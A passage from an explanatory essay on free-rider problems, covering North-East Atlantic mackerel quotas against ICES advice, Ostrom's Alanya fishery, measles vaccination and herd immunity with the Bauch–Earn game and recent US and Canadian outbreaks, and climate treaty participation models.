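| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 950 | 41% | 10.5 |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 900 | 41% | 11.2 |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 937 | 73% | 12.3 |
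| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% | 12.9 |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% | 12.0 |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% | 11.3 |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% | 9.6 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% | 8.7 |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% | 6.4 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% | 4.2 |
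| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 31% | 2.7 (forecast) |

The catch exceeded the advice every year, by 39 per cent on average, yet the stock grew until 2014, mainly because of a run of good breeding years. ICES estimates that about 27 billion two-year-old mackerel joined the stock in 2012, but fewer than 3 billion in 2023. By its current estimates, which are higher than the ones it used at the time, the parties did not fish above the maximum sustainable rate between 2009 and 2021. They exceeded that rate from 2022, because they kept catching about a million tonnes a year from a shrinking stock. The catch was about 11 per cent of the spawning stock in 2014 and 28 per cent in 2024.

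Ignoring the advice was therefore only part of the trouble. Between 2020 and 2024 the fleets took about a million tonnes more than ICES had advised, while the spawning stock fell by over 3.6 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. Even with every tonne of that excess still in the sea, the stock would have shrunk by more than 2.5 million. But it would also have stood at about 3.8 million tonnes in 2025, comfortably above the level at which ICES thinks breeding suffers. (This sum ignores growth, natural deaths and the young that those fish might have produced.)

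### The advice for 2026 and the four-party agreement

ICES puts that critical level at 3.07 million tonnes. With the stock below it, ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 70 per cent less than its advice for 2025. That would give the stock an even chance of being above the critical level in 2027. Even with no fishing, the stock would have a 39 per cent chance of being below it.

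In November 2025 the EU proposed setting the limit at the advised figure. Most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters there, opposed the plan, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). Britain said the coastal states should first agree on a total in their own talks.

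Four of the six then reached a deal without the EU and Greenland. In the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), dated 15 December, the UK, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland set a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the advice. After the four transferred quota among themselves, the UK had 30.55 per cent of the total, Norway 26.40, the Faroes 12.00 and Iceland 10.50. The shares last until the end of 2028, and after that any party can leave on a year's notice.

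The four shares add up to 79.45 per cent, and the others were going to take more than the remaining 20.55 per cent. The Scottish minister Mairi Gougeon told World Fishing, a trade magazine, that the deal would hold the coastal states to about 107.5 per cent of the total, compared with almost 118 per cent without it. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or another 22.5 per cent, bringing the combined claims to about 389,000 tonnes.

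The actual catch should be close to that. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expects about 400,000 tonnes in 2026 (*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). That is 129 per cent above the advice, the largest percentage overshoot since the dispute began, but only about half the 2025 catch. The parties can restrain themselves to some extent when the stock is in danger.

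### The advice for 2027

On 30 September 2026 ICES doubled its recommended catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, after estimating the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. The stock had risen only slightly above the critical level, but ICES advises much more cautiously for a stock below that level than for one just above it. The Norwegian institute's mackerel specialist, Are Salthaug, warned that even if the parties follow the advice, the stock has a 33 per cent chance of being below the critical level in 2028. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) reports the same advice as a cut, because it is 11 per cent less than the fleets were expected to catch in 2026.

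In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, Strong (2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the catch total set for 2026. That is doubtful, because a year earlier ICES had forecast a 2026 spawning stock of between 2.65 and 2.78 million tonnes, whether the fleets caught nothing that year or as much as in 2025. The choice of total could not have raised the stock to 3.2 million. Salthaug credits the smaller catch and a reasonable number of young fish.

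The December agreement fixes the four parties' shares for 2027 but not the total. If the parties adopt the advised figure and claim the same percentages as in 2026, their quotas will add up to about 459,000 tonnes, or 379,000 without Russia. Five of them, all the coastal states except the EU, have also asked ICES to test rules that would always permit some fishing, even on a badly depleted stock (ICES, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, 2026).

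### Why seven parties could not agree

The mackerel parties are few, know one another and meet every year. Small groups are supposed to manage free-rider problems, but these parties are an intermediate group in Olson's sense, and his theory does not predict whether such groups will succeed.

The coastal states have found it harder to agree on shares of the catch than on the total. In October 2024 all six agreed to limit the 2025 catch to 576,958 tonnes, as ICES had advised, but they did not agree on how to divide it, according to the record in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. The parties then set separate quotas that added up to 760,714 tonnes. A government that accepts a smaller share may be held to it for decades, whereas other countries bear part of the damage from another year without a deal. Iceland's 2026 quota, for example, was about 31,000 tonnes. By ICES's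 forecasts, leaving all of it in the sea would have increased the 2027 spawning stock by less than 1 per cent.

Heavy fishing may also strengthen a country's claim to a larger share of the catch. Norway took 19 per cent of the catch in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022, and the 2025 agreement gave it 28.24 per cent before transfers. This does not prove that Norway fished more to win a larger share, and the distribution of the fish also affects countries' claims. But when future shares are unsettled, a country that limits its fishing risks conserving fish for its rivals and weakening its own claim.

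Further talks in March 2026 made no progress on the division, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026), and the parties scheduled another round for 17 and 18 September.

Uncertainty about the stock gives each government a reason to doubt that a cut is necessary. More than 40 per cent of the spawning stock that ICES forecast for 2027 was young fish whose numbers it had to assume. The Pelagic Advisory Council's *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) objects to how ICES chose that assumption. ICES's expert group had based it on breeding since 2014, but a committee that drafts the advice used only the poorer years since 2017. In laboratory experiments, uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation harder, and it may well have done so here. But uncertainty cannot explain the failure over 2025, because the coastal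 states had accepted the scientists' number.

Parties that overfish have seldom faced a penalty. The EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel in 2013, in a dispute mainly about herring, and lifted the ban a year later. Under the 2025 agreement, any catch above a party's quota is deducted from its quota for the next year, but the agreement binds only its signatories.

Buyers have also applied pressure. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* describes how mackerel from the region lost its certification as sustainable. In October 2026 European supermarkets again demanded a lasting solution, according to Sturgeon (2026), in *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*. But losing the label hurts every fleet, including any that has cut its catch, so it strengthens the parties' common interest in an agreement without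 giving any one of them a selective incentive to fish less.

Since 28 August 2026 NEAFC has capped Russian mackerel catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, a penalty aimed at Russia alone. Other members may not refuel boats carrying more than that or take fish from them at sea. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) adds that the EU, the UK and Iceland apply the same restrictions. The measures could matter because Russia used to take about 90 per cent of its catch in international waters. It is much easier for the other parties to punish Russia, which most of them already treat as an adversary, than to punish one another.

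### The fishing sites of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people who had escaped Hardin's tragedy without privatising the resource or handing it to the state. One case in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is an inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey, which the ecologist Fikret Berkes had studied. About a hundred fishers worked there from small boats. In the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets, and members of the local cooperative spent about ten years working out a better system.

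Every September the fishers list everyone entitled to fish and all the usable sites, which are far enough apart that one net does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for their starting places. Until January each boat moves one site east every day, while the fish migrate west. After January the fish head back east, and each boat moves one site west every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best sites. Enforcement takes very little effort, because a fisher whose turn has come at a good site will arrive early and object if someone else has taken it.

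By comparing long-lasting institutions with ones that had failed, Ostrom arrived at eight "design principles" that the lasting ones tended to share.

| Ostrom's principle | Alanya | The mackerel parties |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly: a yearly list, but open to anyone with a licence | No: the fish move and the parties dispute who is entitled to them |
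| Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in proportion to benefits | Yes: the rotation reverses when the fish migration does | No settled rule for shares |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Yes | Yes for governments, less so for crews |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Yes: the fishers themselves | Partly: each state reports its own catch, and ICES estimates the total |
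| Penalties that start small and increase | Yes, mostly social pressure | Hardly any, except against Russia |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Informally, in the coffee house | Yearly talks, but no one who can impose a decision |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Partly: the mayor and the police keep copies of the list | Yes: the parties are governments |
| For large resources, several layers of organisation | Not needed | National quotas exist, but no agreement covers all the parties |

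The mackerel parties are weakest on boundaries, penalties and settling disputes. Monitoring is better and should improve further, since boats that fish for mackerel and similar species in British waters must carry electronic monitoring from 2027. But the parties will still have to agree on how to divide the catch, however exactly it is recorded.

The comparison makes Alanya look better than it should, because its rules settle who fishes where but do not limit the total catch. A fisher who takes another's place harms one particular person, who is there to see it, while the damage from catching an extra tonne of mackerel is spread over seven parties and several years. Ostrom rated Alanya's institutions as fragile.

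### Evidence for and against the principles

Ostrom derived the principles from a modest number of cases, so they needed testing on others. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They proposed splitting three of them into two parts each. For example, they separated clear boundaries around the users from clear boundaries around the resource, since a fishery may have one without the other.

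In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied which combinations of principles go with success in 69 cases from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear rules about who belongs mattered more when the resource moves around, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more when it stays put. Rules suited to local conditions, and shares in proportion to what people put in, were important for both kinds of resource. On this evidence, the clear membership rules that the mackerel parties lack are what a fishery like theirs needs most.

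Other work suggests Ostrom's list of principles is incomplete. *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), by Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo, compared 130 fisheries that governments and fishers manage together. Strong local leadership, which is not on the list, was the best predictor of success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas.

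All three studies rely largely on cases that researchers chose to write about, which are probably not typical. The studies also cannot easily separate cause from effect, because people who already trust one another find it easier to set up monitoring and agree on penalties. Some of the principles may therefore be signs of successful cooperation as much as causes of it. Most of the cases are also local, and the users can usually turn to a court or an official if their own arrangements break down. The mackerel parties would have to create such an authority themselves, and each would have to accept that the authority might award it less fish than it takes now.

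## Measles vaccination and the loss of herd immunity

Measles vaccination protects the child who receives it and also removes one person through whom the virus could reach others. When enough people are immune, outbreaks die out before they reach most of those who are not, including babies too young for the vaccine. Epidemiologists can estimate this threshold from a single number. The wider protection is called herd immunity, and it is a public good.

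### Where the threshold comes from

R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Estimates for measles usually range from 12 to 18, and the examples here use 15. If a share p of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects

R0 × (1 − p)

An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives the herd immunity threshold:

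p = 1 − 1/R0

With R0 at 15, the threshold is 93.3 per cent.

| Share of people immune | People each case infects, on average | Average outbreak from one imported case |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.45 | 1.8 cases |
| 96% | 0.60 | 2.5 cases |
| 95% | 0.75 | 4 cases |
| 94% | 0.90 | 10 cases |
| 90% | 1.50 | Can keep growing |

At 95 per cent, a traveller who brings measles home infects 0.75 people on average, and those people infect another 0.56. The chain ends after an average of four cases, including the traveller's. A fall from 97 to 96 per cent adds less than one case to the average total, but a fall from 95 to 94 per cent adds six. Each refusal therefore adds more cases as the population gets closer to the threshold. Herd immunity weakens before it fails, unlike the drains in Hume's meadow, which worked perfectly until the fifty-first household defected.

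Vaccine coverage has to be slightly higher than the herd immunity threshold because the vaccine sometimes fails. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026) estimates that one dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is 93 per cent effective against measles and two doses are 97 per cent effective. If vaccination were the only source of immunity, 96.2 per cent of people would need both doses for immunity to reach 93.3 per cent. The usual official target of 95 per cent coverage therefore leaves little or no margin.

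### Bauch and Earn's game

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out how many parents would vaccinate if each considered only their own child's health. Let r be the risk that a parent sees in the vaccine, divided by the risk that the parent sees in catching measles. If the vaccine seems a tenth as dangerous as the disease, r is 0.1. The parent will vaccinate if

chance that an unvaccinated child catches measles > r

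That chance depends on what other parents do. When measles circulates at a steady level, each case infects exactly one other person on average, so one person in R0 must still be susceptible. With R0 at 15, this means that about 6.7 people in every hundred go through life with neither the vaccine nor the disease. If parents vaccinate 90 children in every hundred, 10 remain unprotected. Of those, 6.7 escape measles and 3.3 catch it, so an unvaccinated child has a one in three chance of infection. For any coverage p below the threshold, the chance is

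1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

Coverage settles where this chance equals r, because parents then have nothing to gain by switching in either direction. Solving for p gives the self-interested level of coverage:

p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

| Perceived relative risk (r) | Self-interested coverage | Children in every hundred who catch measles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 93.3 |

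At the herd immunity threshold, measles dies out and the chance of infection is zero. A parent who sees any risk in the vaccine then has a reason to skip it, so coverage driven by self-interest always stays below the threshold. *Rapid emergence of free riding behavior* gives the same explanation for why models often predict that full coverage is not a Nash equilibrium.

The gap between vaccination coverage and the threshold always equals the share of children who catch measles. At 92.6 per cent coverage, for example, both are 0.7 per cent. In the long run, then, one more vaccination prevents one infection. When r is 0.1, the vaccinated child would have had only a 10 per cent chance of infection without the vaccine, so nine-tenths of the benefit goes to other families. If everyone's health counts equally, parents should keep vaccinating up to the threshold as long as the vaccine is less dangerous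 than measles. They stop early because they consider only the tenth of the benefit that goes to their own child.

If parents judged the risks accurately, this would hardly matter. In rich countries measles kills between one and three of every thousand children who catch it, while a severe allergic reaction follows about one MMR dose in a million. Even with r at 0.001, which probably overstates the vaccine's relative risk, the shortfall would be less than one child in ten thousand. In this game the shortfall is large only if parents overestimate the danger of the vaccine or underestimate the danger of the disease. The model leaves out the time and trouble of getting a child vaccinated, which could matter more than the true medical risk.

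Bauch and Earn found that rising fear of a vaccine tends to reduce uptake more for more infectious diseases, although by their formula this depends on the severity of the scare. If vaccination stops altogether, coverage falls from 92.6 per cent for a disease with an R0 of 15, but only from 77.8 per cent for one with an R0 of 5. If r, the perceived risk of vaccination relative to infection, rises only from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls less for the more infectious disease, by 6 points compared with 18.

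Bauch and Earn also concluded that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if parents come to see the vaccine as much safer. In England and Wales, whooping cough vaccine coverage fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 30 per cent in the 1970s and took more than a decade to recover. *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices*, published by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, attributes slow recoveries partly to lost trust and partly to parents waiting for others to vaccinate first. *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (2024) demonstrates that some versions of the game have several equilibria. A scare could move a population from high coverage to low coverage and leave it there after the fear had passed.

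The game describes the United States between 2000 and 2024 poorly. Measles was so rare that an unvaccinated child had almost no chance of catching it, so under the game's assumptions, any parent who saw any risk in the vaccine would have refused it. Yet 95.2 per cent of kindergartners had the required MMR doses in the 2019–20 school year. School entry rules, habit, trust in doctors and concern for other people's children may all have contributed.

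### Safe averages and unsafe communities

The threshold of 93.3 per cent holds only if everyone mixes evenly, but children mostly meet others from their own school, neighbourhood or church. Suppose a region has ten communities of equal size. In nine of them 97 per cent of people are immune, and in the tenth only 70 per cent are. The average is 94.3 per cent, above the threshold. If the communities mixed evenly, each case would infect 0.86 people and outbreaks would die out. But if people meet only their own neighbours, each case in the tenth community infects 4.5 others, and nearly everyone there without immunity will catch measles.

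A refusal therefore does much more harm in some places than in others. If 1 per cent of people in one of the well-protected communities lost their immunity, each case there would infect 0.60 others instead of 0.45. If the same number of people became immune in the tenth community, each case there would still infect 4.35 others, so an outbreak would not stop.

In Gaines County in west Texas, the centre of a measles outbreak in 2025, about 82 per cent of kindergartners had both MMR doses, compared with about 93 per cent in Texas as a whole. The outbreak reached 762 cases, more than half of them in that county, and two children died.

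National averages can therefore be falsely reassuring. When the US figures for 2025–26 were published in August 2026, CDC (2026) stressed that vaccination rates "remained high" and had fallen by only 0.1 per cent. The measles figures for the rest of the year were much less reassuring.

### The United States and Canada up to December 2026

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, which meant the virus no longer spread continuously within the country, although travellers still brought it in.

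| Year | Confirmed US cases | New outbreaks | Share of cases linked to outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59 | 4 | 49% |
| 2024 | 285 | 16 | 69% |
| 2025 | 2,289 | 48 | 90% |
| 2026, to 3 December | 6,943 | 43 | 95% |

The 2026 total is the highest since 1991. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) cites the CDC's latest count, in which 775 patients went to hospital and about 97 per cent of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. The CDC lists 12 deaths, up from three in 2025. Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) reports that state health departments count at least 15, including nine in Pennsylvania and four in Wisconsin. Officials are still working on a standard definition of a measles death.

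A few outbreaks caused the rise. Between 6 August and 3 December the CDC recorded only five new outbreaks, but cases from outbreaks that had begun in 2026 rose from 936 to 5,228. Most American outbreaks involve six people or fewer, usually in one household. The few that become very large have presumably reached communities like the tenth one in the example.

The share of kindergartners with the required MMR doses fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, leaving about 280,000 at risk. If the whole country had the same coverage and no other immunity, each case would infect about 1.6 others. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* records a fall in 2025–26 for every vaccine it reports. MMR coverage was below 95 per cent in all but 11 states, according to *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026), from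 CCF, a research centre at Georgetown University. Non-medical exemptions, which let parents refuse for religious or personal reasons, rose from 1.9 per cent of kindergartners in 2020–21 to 4.0 per cent.

On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. A country loses this status when the same strain has spread continuously for at least 12 months. PAHO had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths in the Americas by 13 November, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

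Canada had lost its elimination status a year earlier. Its outbreak began in October 2024 and spread to ten provinces and territories, with more than 6,400 cases. Two infants who caught measles in the womb died after birth (Alberga, *Measles outbreak over after 2 years, thousands infected in Canada*, 2026). The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over* (2026) declared the outbreak over on 19 October 2026, more than two months after the last linked case. Canada can regain its status after 12 months without transmission of that strain, probably no earlier than the summer of 2027. Ontario, which had its largest outbreak in decades, had only 35 cases in 2026 up to 13 October (Public Health Ontario, *Measles in Ontario*, 2026).

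Canada's experience suggests that a country can lose control of measles for two years and then regain it. Outbreaks slow as people in the affected communities catch the virus or get vaccinated, and as health workers trace contacts. But children are born every year, and if their parents refuse vaccination too, the community will become vulnerable again.

### What further declines would do

Both countries still have most of the benefit of vaccination. Before the vaccine, measles hospitalized about 48,000 Americans and killed 400 to 500 each year. In *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (2025), Mathew Kiang, Kate Bubar and colleagues simulated how much of that burden could return over 25 years.

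| Change in childhood MMR vaccination | Estimated measles cases over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 5% increase | 5,800 |
| No change | 851,300 |
| 10% fall | 11.1 million |
| 50% fall | 51.2 million |

A 10 per cent fall in vaccination multiplies measles cases by 13, because it takes much of the country from around the herd immunity threshold to well below it. After that, cases rise roughly in line with the shortfall, as they do in Bauch and Earn's game. A 5 per cent increase in vaccination would prevent more than 99 per cent of the cases expected at current rates.

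If vaccination rates stayed the same, measles became established again in 83 per cent of the simulations, after 21 years on average. The United States lost its elimination status about a year and a half after the study appeared. The simulations treated each state as a single population and so left out pockets of refusal within states, which probably made the results for the early years too optimistic.

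### Is refusal free riding?

Most parents who refuse vaccination in Bauch and Earn's game are free riders, because they would vaccinate if nobody else did. But a parent who thinks the vaccine is more dangerous than measles would refuse no matter what other people did. That parent's child still benefits from herd immunity, but the parent's decision doesn't depend on it.

These motives lead to different patterns of refusal. When neighbours stop vaccinating, a free rider's child is in more danger, which gives the parent a reason to vaccinate. Free riding should therefore even out coverage between communities, but refusal clusters. Bodine-Baron, Nowak and colleagues (2013), in *Conforming and Non-conforming Peer Effects in Vaccination Decisions*, distinguish parents who follow their peers from those who do the opposite. The clusters suggest that copying is usually the stronger influence, or that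 parents with similar beliefs live near one another.

Some people do respond to danger as a free rider would, by getting vaccinated when the risk of infection rises. New Mexico had 99 measles cases in 2025, and MMR vaccinations rose by 55 per cent during the state's response, according to *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. But the state's response could also have persuaded parents or made the vaccine easier to get, so fear of infection may not explain the whole increase.

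Parents who refuse mostly say they are worried about the vaccine. In the summer of 2025 the Washington Post and KFF, a health policy organisation, surveyed American parents and found that about one in six had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine other than those for flu and Covid. About two-thirds of this group cited side effects, about half did not trust that vaccines were safe, and about half thought some recommended vaccines were unnecessary. The last answer could include free riding, since other people's vaccinations can make a disease so rare that the vaccine seems unnecessary. Few parents are likely to tell an interviewer outright that they are relying on others to take the vaccine's risks.

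An Israeli polio campaign in 2013 provides a better test of whether parents will vaccinate for other people's sake. Most Israeli children had already received an injected vaccine that protected them from paralysis, but they could still carry the virus. The government offered them oral drops mainly to stop them from passing it on, and most eligible children received the drops. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* reports a telephone survey of 1,015 parents and compares several game-theoretic models with their answers. The best-fitting model included a concern for others, but only some parents understood that the campaign was for other people's benefit. Many may have followed official advice or thought that their own child needed the drops.

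#### Telling people about herd immunity

Explaining herd immunity could encourage people to protect others, or it could lead them to think they can safely skip the vaccine. Cornelia Betsch, Robert Böhm and Lars Korn tested this in *Inviting Free-Riders or Appealing to Prosocial Behavior?* (2013), an online experiment with 342 people. Participants were less willing to get vaccinated after reading a message that stressed how other people's vaccinations protect them. They were more willing when the message stressed how their own vaccination protects others, but only if getting the vaccine took little effort.

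In a later experiment, reported in *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy* (2017), Betsch and others explained herd immunity to participants from Asia, Europe and North America. Willingness to vaccinate rose overall, and the effect was strongest in the Western countries, where people put less emphasis on collective benefits.

Both experiments asked about imaginary diseases, but *Vaccine Message Framing and Parents' Intent to Immunize Their Infants for MMR* (2014), by Kristin Hendrix and colleagues, asked 802 American parents about vaccinating their own babies with a real vaccine. On a scale from 0 to 100, parents' average intention to vaccinate was 86.3 with standard information, 91.6 when the message added the benefits to the child, and 86.4 when it added only the benefits to society. The appeal to the common good made practically no difference, though it didn't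 encourage free riding either.

Free riding is easier to produce in a laboratory. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (2014), Yoko Ibuka and colleagues had groups play a computer game about a disease labeled influenza. Players were less likely to vaccinate after a round in which more of their group had done so. They could see the vaccination rate and had no reason to mistrust the vaccine. Few parents know the rate at their child's school, and many who refuse the measles vaccine mistrust it.

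The evidence therefore suggests that free riding accounts for a minority of refusals. But the incentive Bauch and Earn describe still makes the problem worse. When herd immunity keeps measles rare, a parent with a mistaken fear of the vaccine can refuse it without seeing any harm result.

### Mandates, exemptions and easier access

A school that admits only vaccinated children gives parents a selective incentive to vaccinate, which works on mistrustful parents as well as free riders. Exemptions weaken this incentive by letting parents refuse vaccination without losing the school place. California ended non-medical exemptions in 2016. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions and changes in vaccine coverage* (Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues, 2019) uses other states to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and finds that the policy raised kindergarten MMR coverage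 by 3.3 percentage points and medical exemptions by 0.4 points. Medical exemptions presumably rose because some parents found a doctor willing to sign one. Home-schooled children did not have to comply, so the school figures may exaggerate the gain in coverage.

Olivia Vaz and colleagues (2020) compared 29 European countries in *Mandatory Vaccination in Europe*. Measles vaccination coverage was 3.7 percentage points higher in countries with a mandate, and each additional €500 in the maximum fine was associated with another 0.8 points. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from California because countries that adopt mandates may differ from the others in other ways.

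Governments can also make vaccination easier. In *Patient reminder and recall interventions to improve immunization rates* (2018), Julie Jacobson Vann and colleagues reviewed trials of reminders such as letters, calls and texts, and found that they raised vaccination by about 8 percentage points on average. In *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (2010), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported a randomised trial in villages where few children had all their vaccines. They provided reliable monthly clinics in some villages, and in others they also gave parents lentils and a set of metal plates.

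| Measure | Effect on vaccination |
|---|---|
| End of non-medical exemptions in California | 3.3 points higher for MMR |
| Mandates in Europe | 3.7 points higher for measles |
| Reminders | About 8 points higher on average |
| Reliable clinics in Indian villages | 18% of children fully vaccinated, against 6% without them |
| Reliable clinics with lentils and plates | 39% fully vaccinated, against 6% without either |

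The larger effects came mostly from places or groups with more room for improvement. California's coverage was already above 90 per cent, and most of the parents it still had to reach were harder to persuade. A text message does little for a parent who has decided against the vaccine. Nyathi and colleagues found the largest gains in the counties with the lowest initial coverage, where an additional vaccination is most useful.

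Easier access could still raise average American coverage by a useful amount. In 2025–26, 7.6 per cent of kindergartners did not have the required MMR doses, but only 4.2 per cent had an exemption from any vaccine (Axios, *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026*, 2026). At least 3.4 per cent were therefore neither exempt nor up to date. Some had probably missed an appointment or failed to hand in their records. If all these children caught up, coverage would reach at least 95.8 per cent, even if every exemption remained.

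The average would then be above the target, but the pockets of refusal would remain. In 24 states, more than 5 per cent of kindergartners have exemptions, and if most of these cover MMR, those states can't reach 95 per cent through reminders and clinics alone. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that recommended splitting MMR into three shots at separate visits. Parents would then need more trips to give their children the same protection.

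## Climate treaties and the countries that emit one per cent

A parent can reason that one more unvaccinated child will barely affect a country's protection against measles, and a government can reason similarly about its country's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, asked how it could be right to demand more of his citizens than of others "when our share of global emissions is less than 1%". *‘But we’re just 1% of emissions’* describes Scott Morrison making the same argument as Australia's prime minister in 2019, citing his country's 1.3 per cent share.

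In *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, Vowell counted more than 200 newspaper articles containing the claim that a country's share of around 1 per cent of global emissions is a reason to cut them more slowly. The articles appeared in 27 countries, which together emit over 21 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, more than the United States and India combined.

### What the small emitters add up to

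The *2025 report* from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, lists each country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2024. China emitted 33.1 per cent of the world total and the United States 11.7 per cent. India, Russia, Japan, Iran and Indonesia were the only other countries that emitted 2 per cent or more. The following totals cover the remaining countries and exclude international aviation and shipping.

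| How the units are drawn | Combined share of all units below 1% | Combined share of all units below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Every country separately | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| The European Union as one unit | 15.7% | 26.1% |

Countries that each produce less than 2 per cent of global emissions together produce 32.3 per cent, almost as much as China. This group includes all 27 EU members if they are counted separately, but none of them if the EU is counted as a single emitter. If the fifty American states were counted separately, all of them, including Texas, would fall below 2 per cent, and the group's share would rise to 44.0 per cent. China's 31 mainland provinces would average just over 1 per cent each. Drawing more borders can therefore divide a large emitter into many negligible ones without affecting the climate.

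A country's share of emissions also depends on the period counted. Britain emits less than 1 per cent of today's carbon dioxide but has emitted 4.5 per cent of the total so far, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Why “my country only emits 1% of emissions” is no excuse*. Evans (2026), in *World’s biggest historic polluter*, puts American emissions since 1850 at 542 billion tonnes and Chinese emissions at 336 billion.

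A small emitter can't do much about the climate alone. The UN Environment Programme estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels add about 0.1°C to peak warming (Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*). A country with 1 per cent of emissions would therefore add about 0.005°C if it kept emitting at this rate for 25 years. But stopping would also cost it only about a hundredth of what it would cost the whole world. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does 100 dollars' worth of damage and costs 50 dollars to avoid, the world gains when a country avoids it, whether that country is China or Luxembourg.

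Borders affect how much of the benefit from cutting emissions goes to the country that pays for it. If spending 50 dollars prevents 100 dollars of climate damage worldwide, a country that suffers 1 per cent of the damage gets back 1 dollar, and one that suffers 20 per cent gets back 20. Small countries therefore usually have more reason to free ride, as small fishing fleets do. Countries can weaken that incentive by deciding together, as EU members partly do, because a group counts the benefits to all its members. A treaty could in principle do this for the whole world.

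### A treaty with four members

No court or police force can make a government join a treaty or stay in one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His models suggested that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. In *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) set out a simple version of the model, based on Barrett's 2003 book.

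Suppose that a hundred identical countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 10, and that every cut brings a benefit of 3 to each of the hundred, including the country that makes it. A country acting alone loses 7 by cutting, whatever the others do. Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. If n countries have signed, each cut costs 10 and brings the signatories 3n between them. They will therefore cut only if

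3n ≥ 10

Three signatories would receive 9 for each cut, so they do nothing. Four would receive 12, so all four cut.

| Signatories | Each signatory gains | A signatory would get by leaving | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| 50 | 140 | 147 | 150 |
| 100 | 290 | 297 | – |

Only a treaty of four countries is stable. Four is the smallest coalition whose members gain from cutting, so if one leaves, the other three will stop cutting and the one that left will lose its gain of 2. A fifth country has no reason to join, since it gets 12 as an outsider and would get 5 as a member. In any larger treaty, a member can leave and the rest will keep cutting. Under the treaty of four, the hundred countries gain a total of 1,160 out of a possible 29,000.

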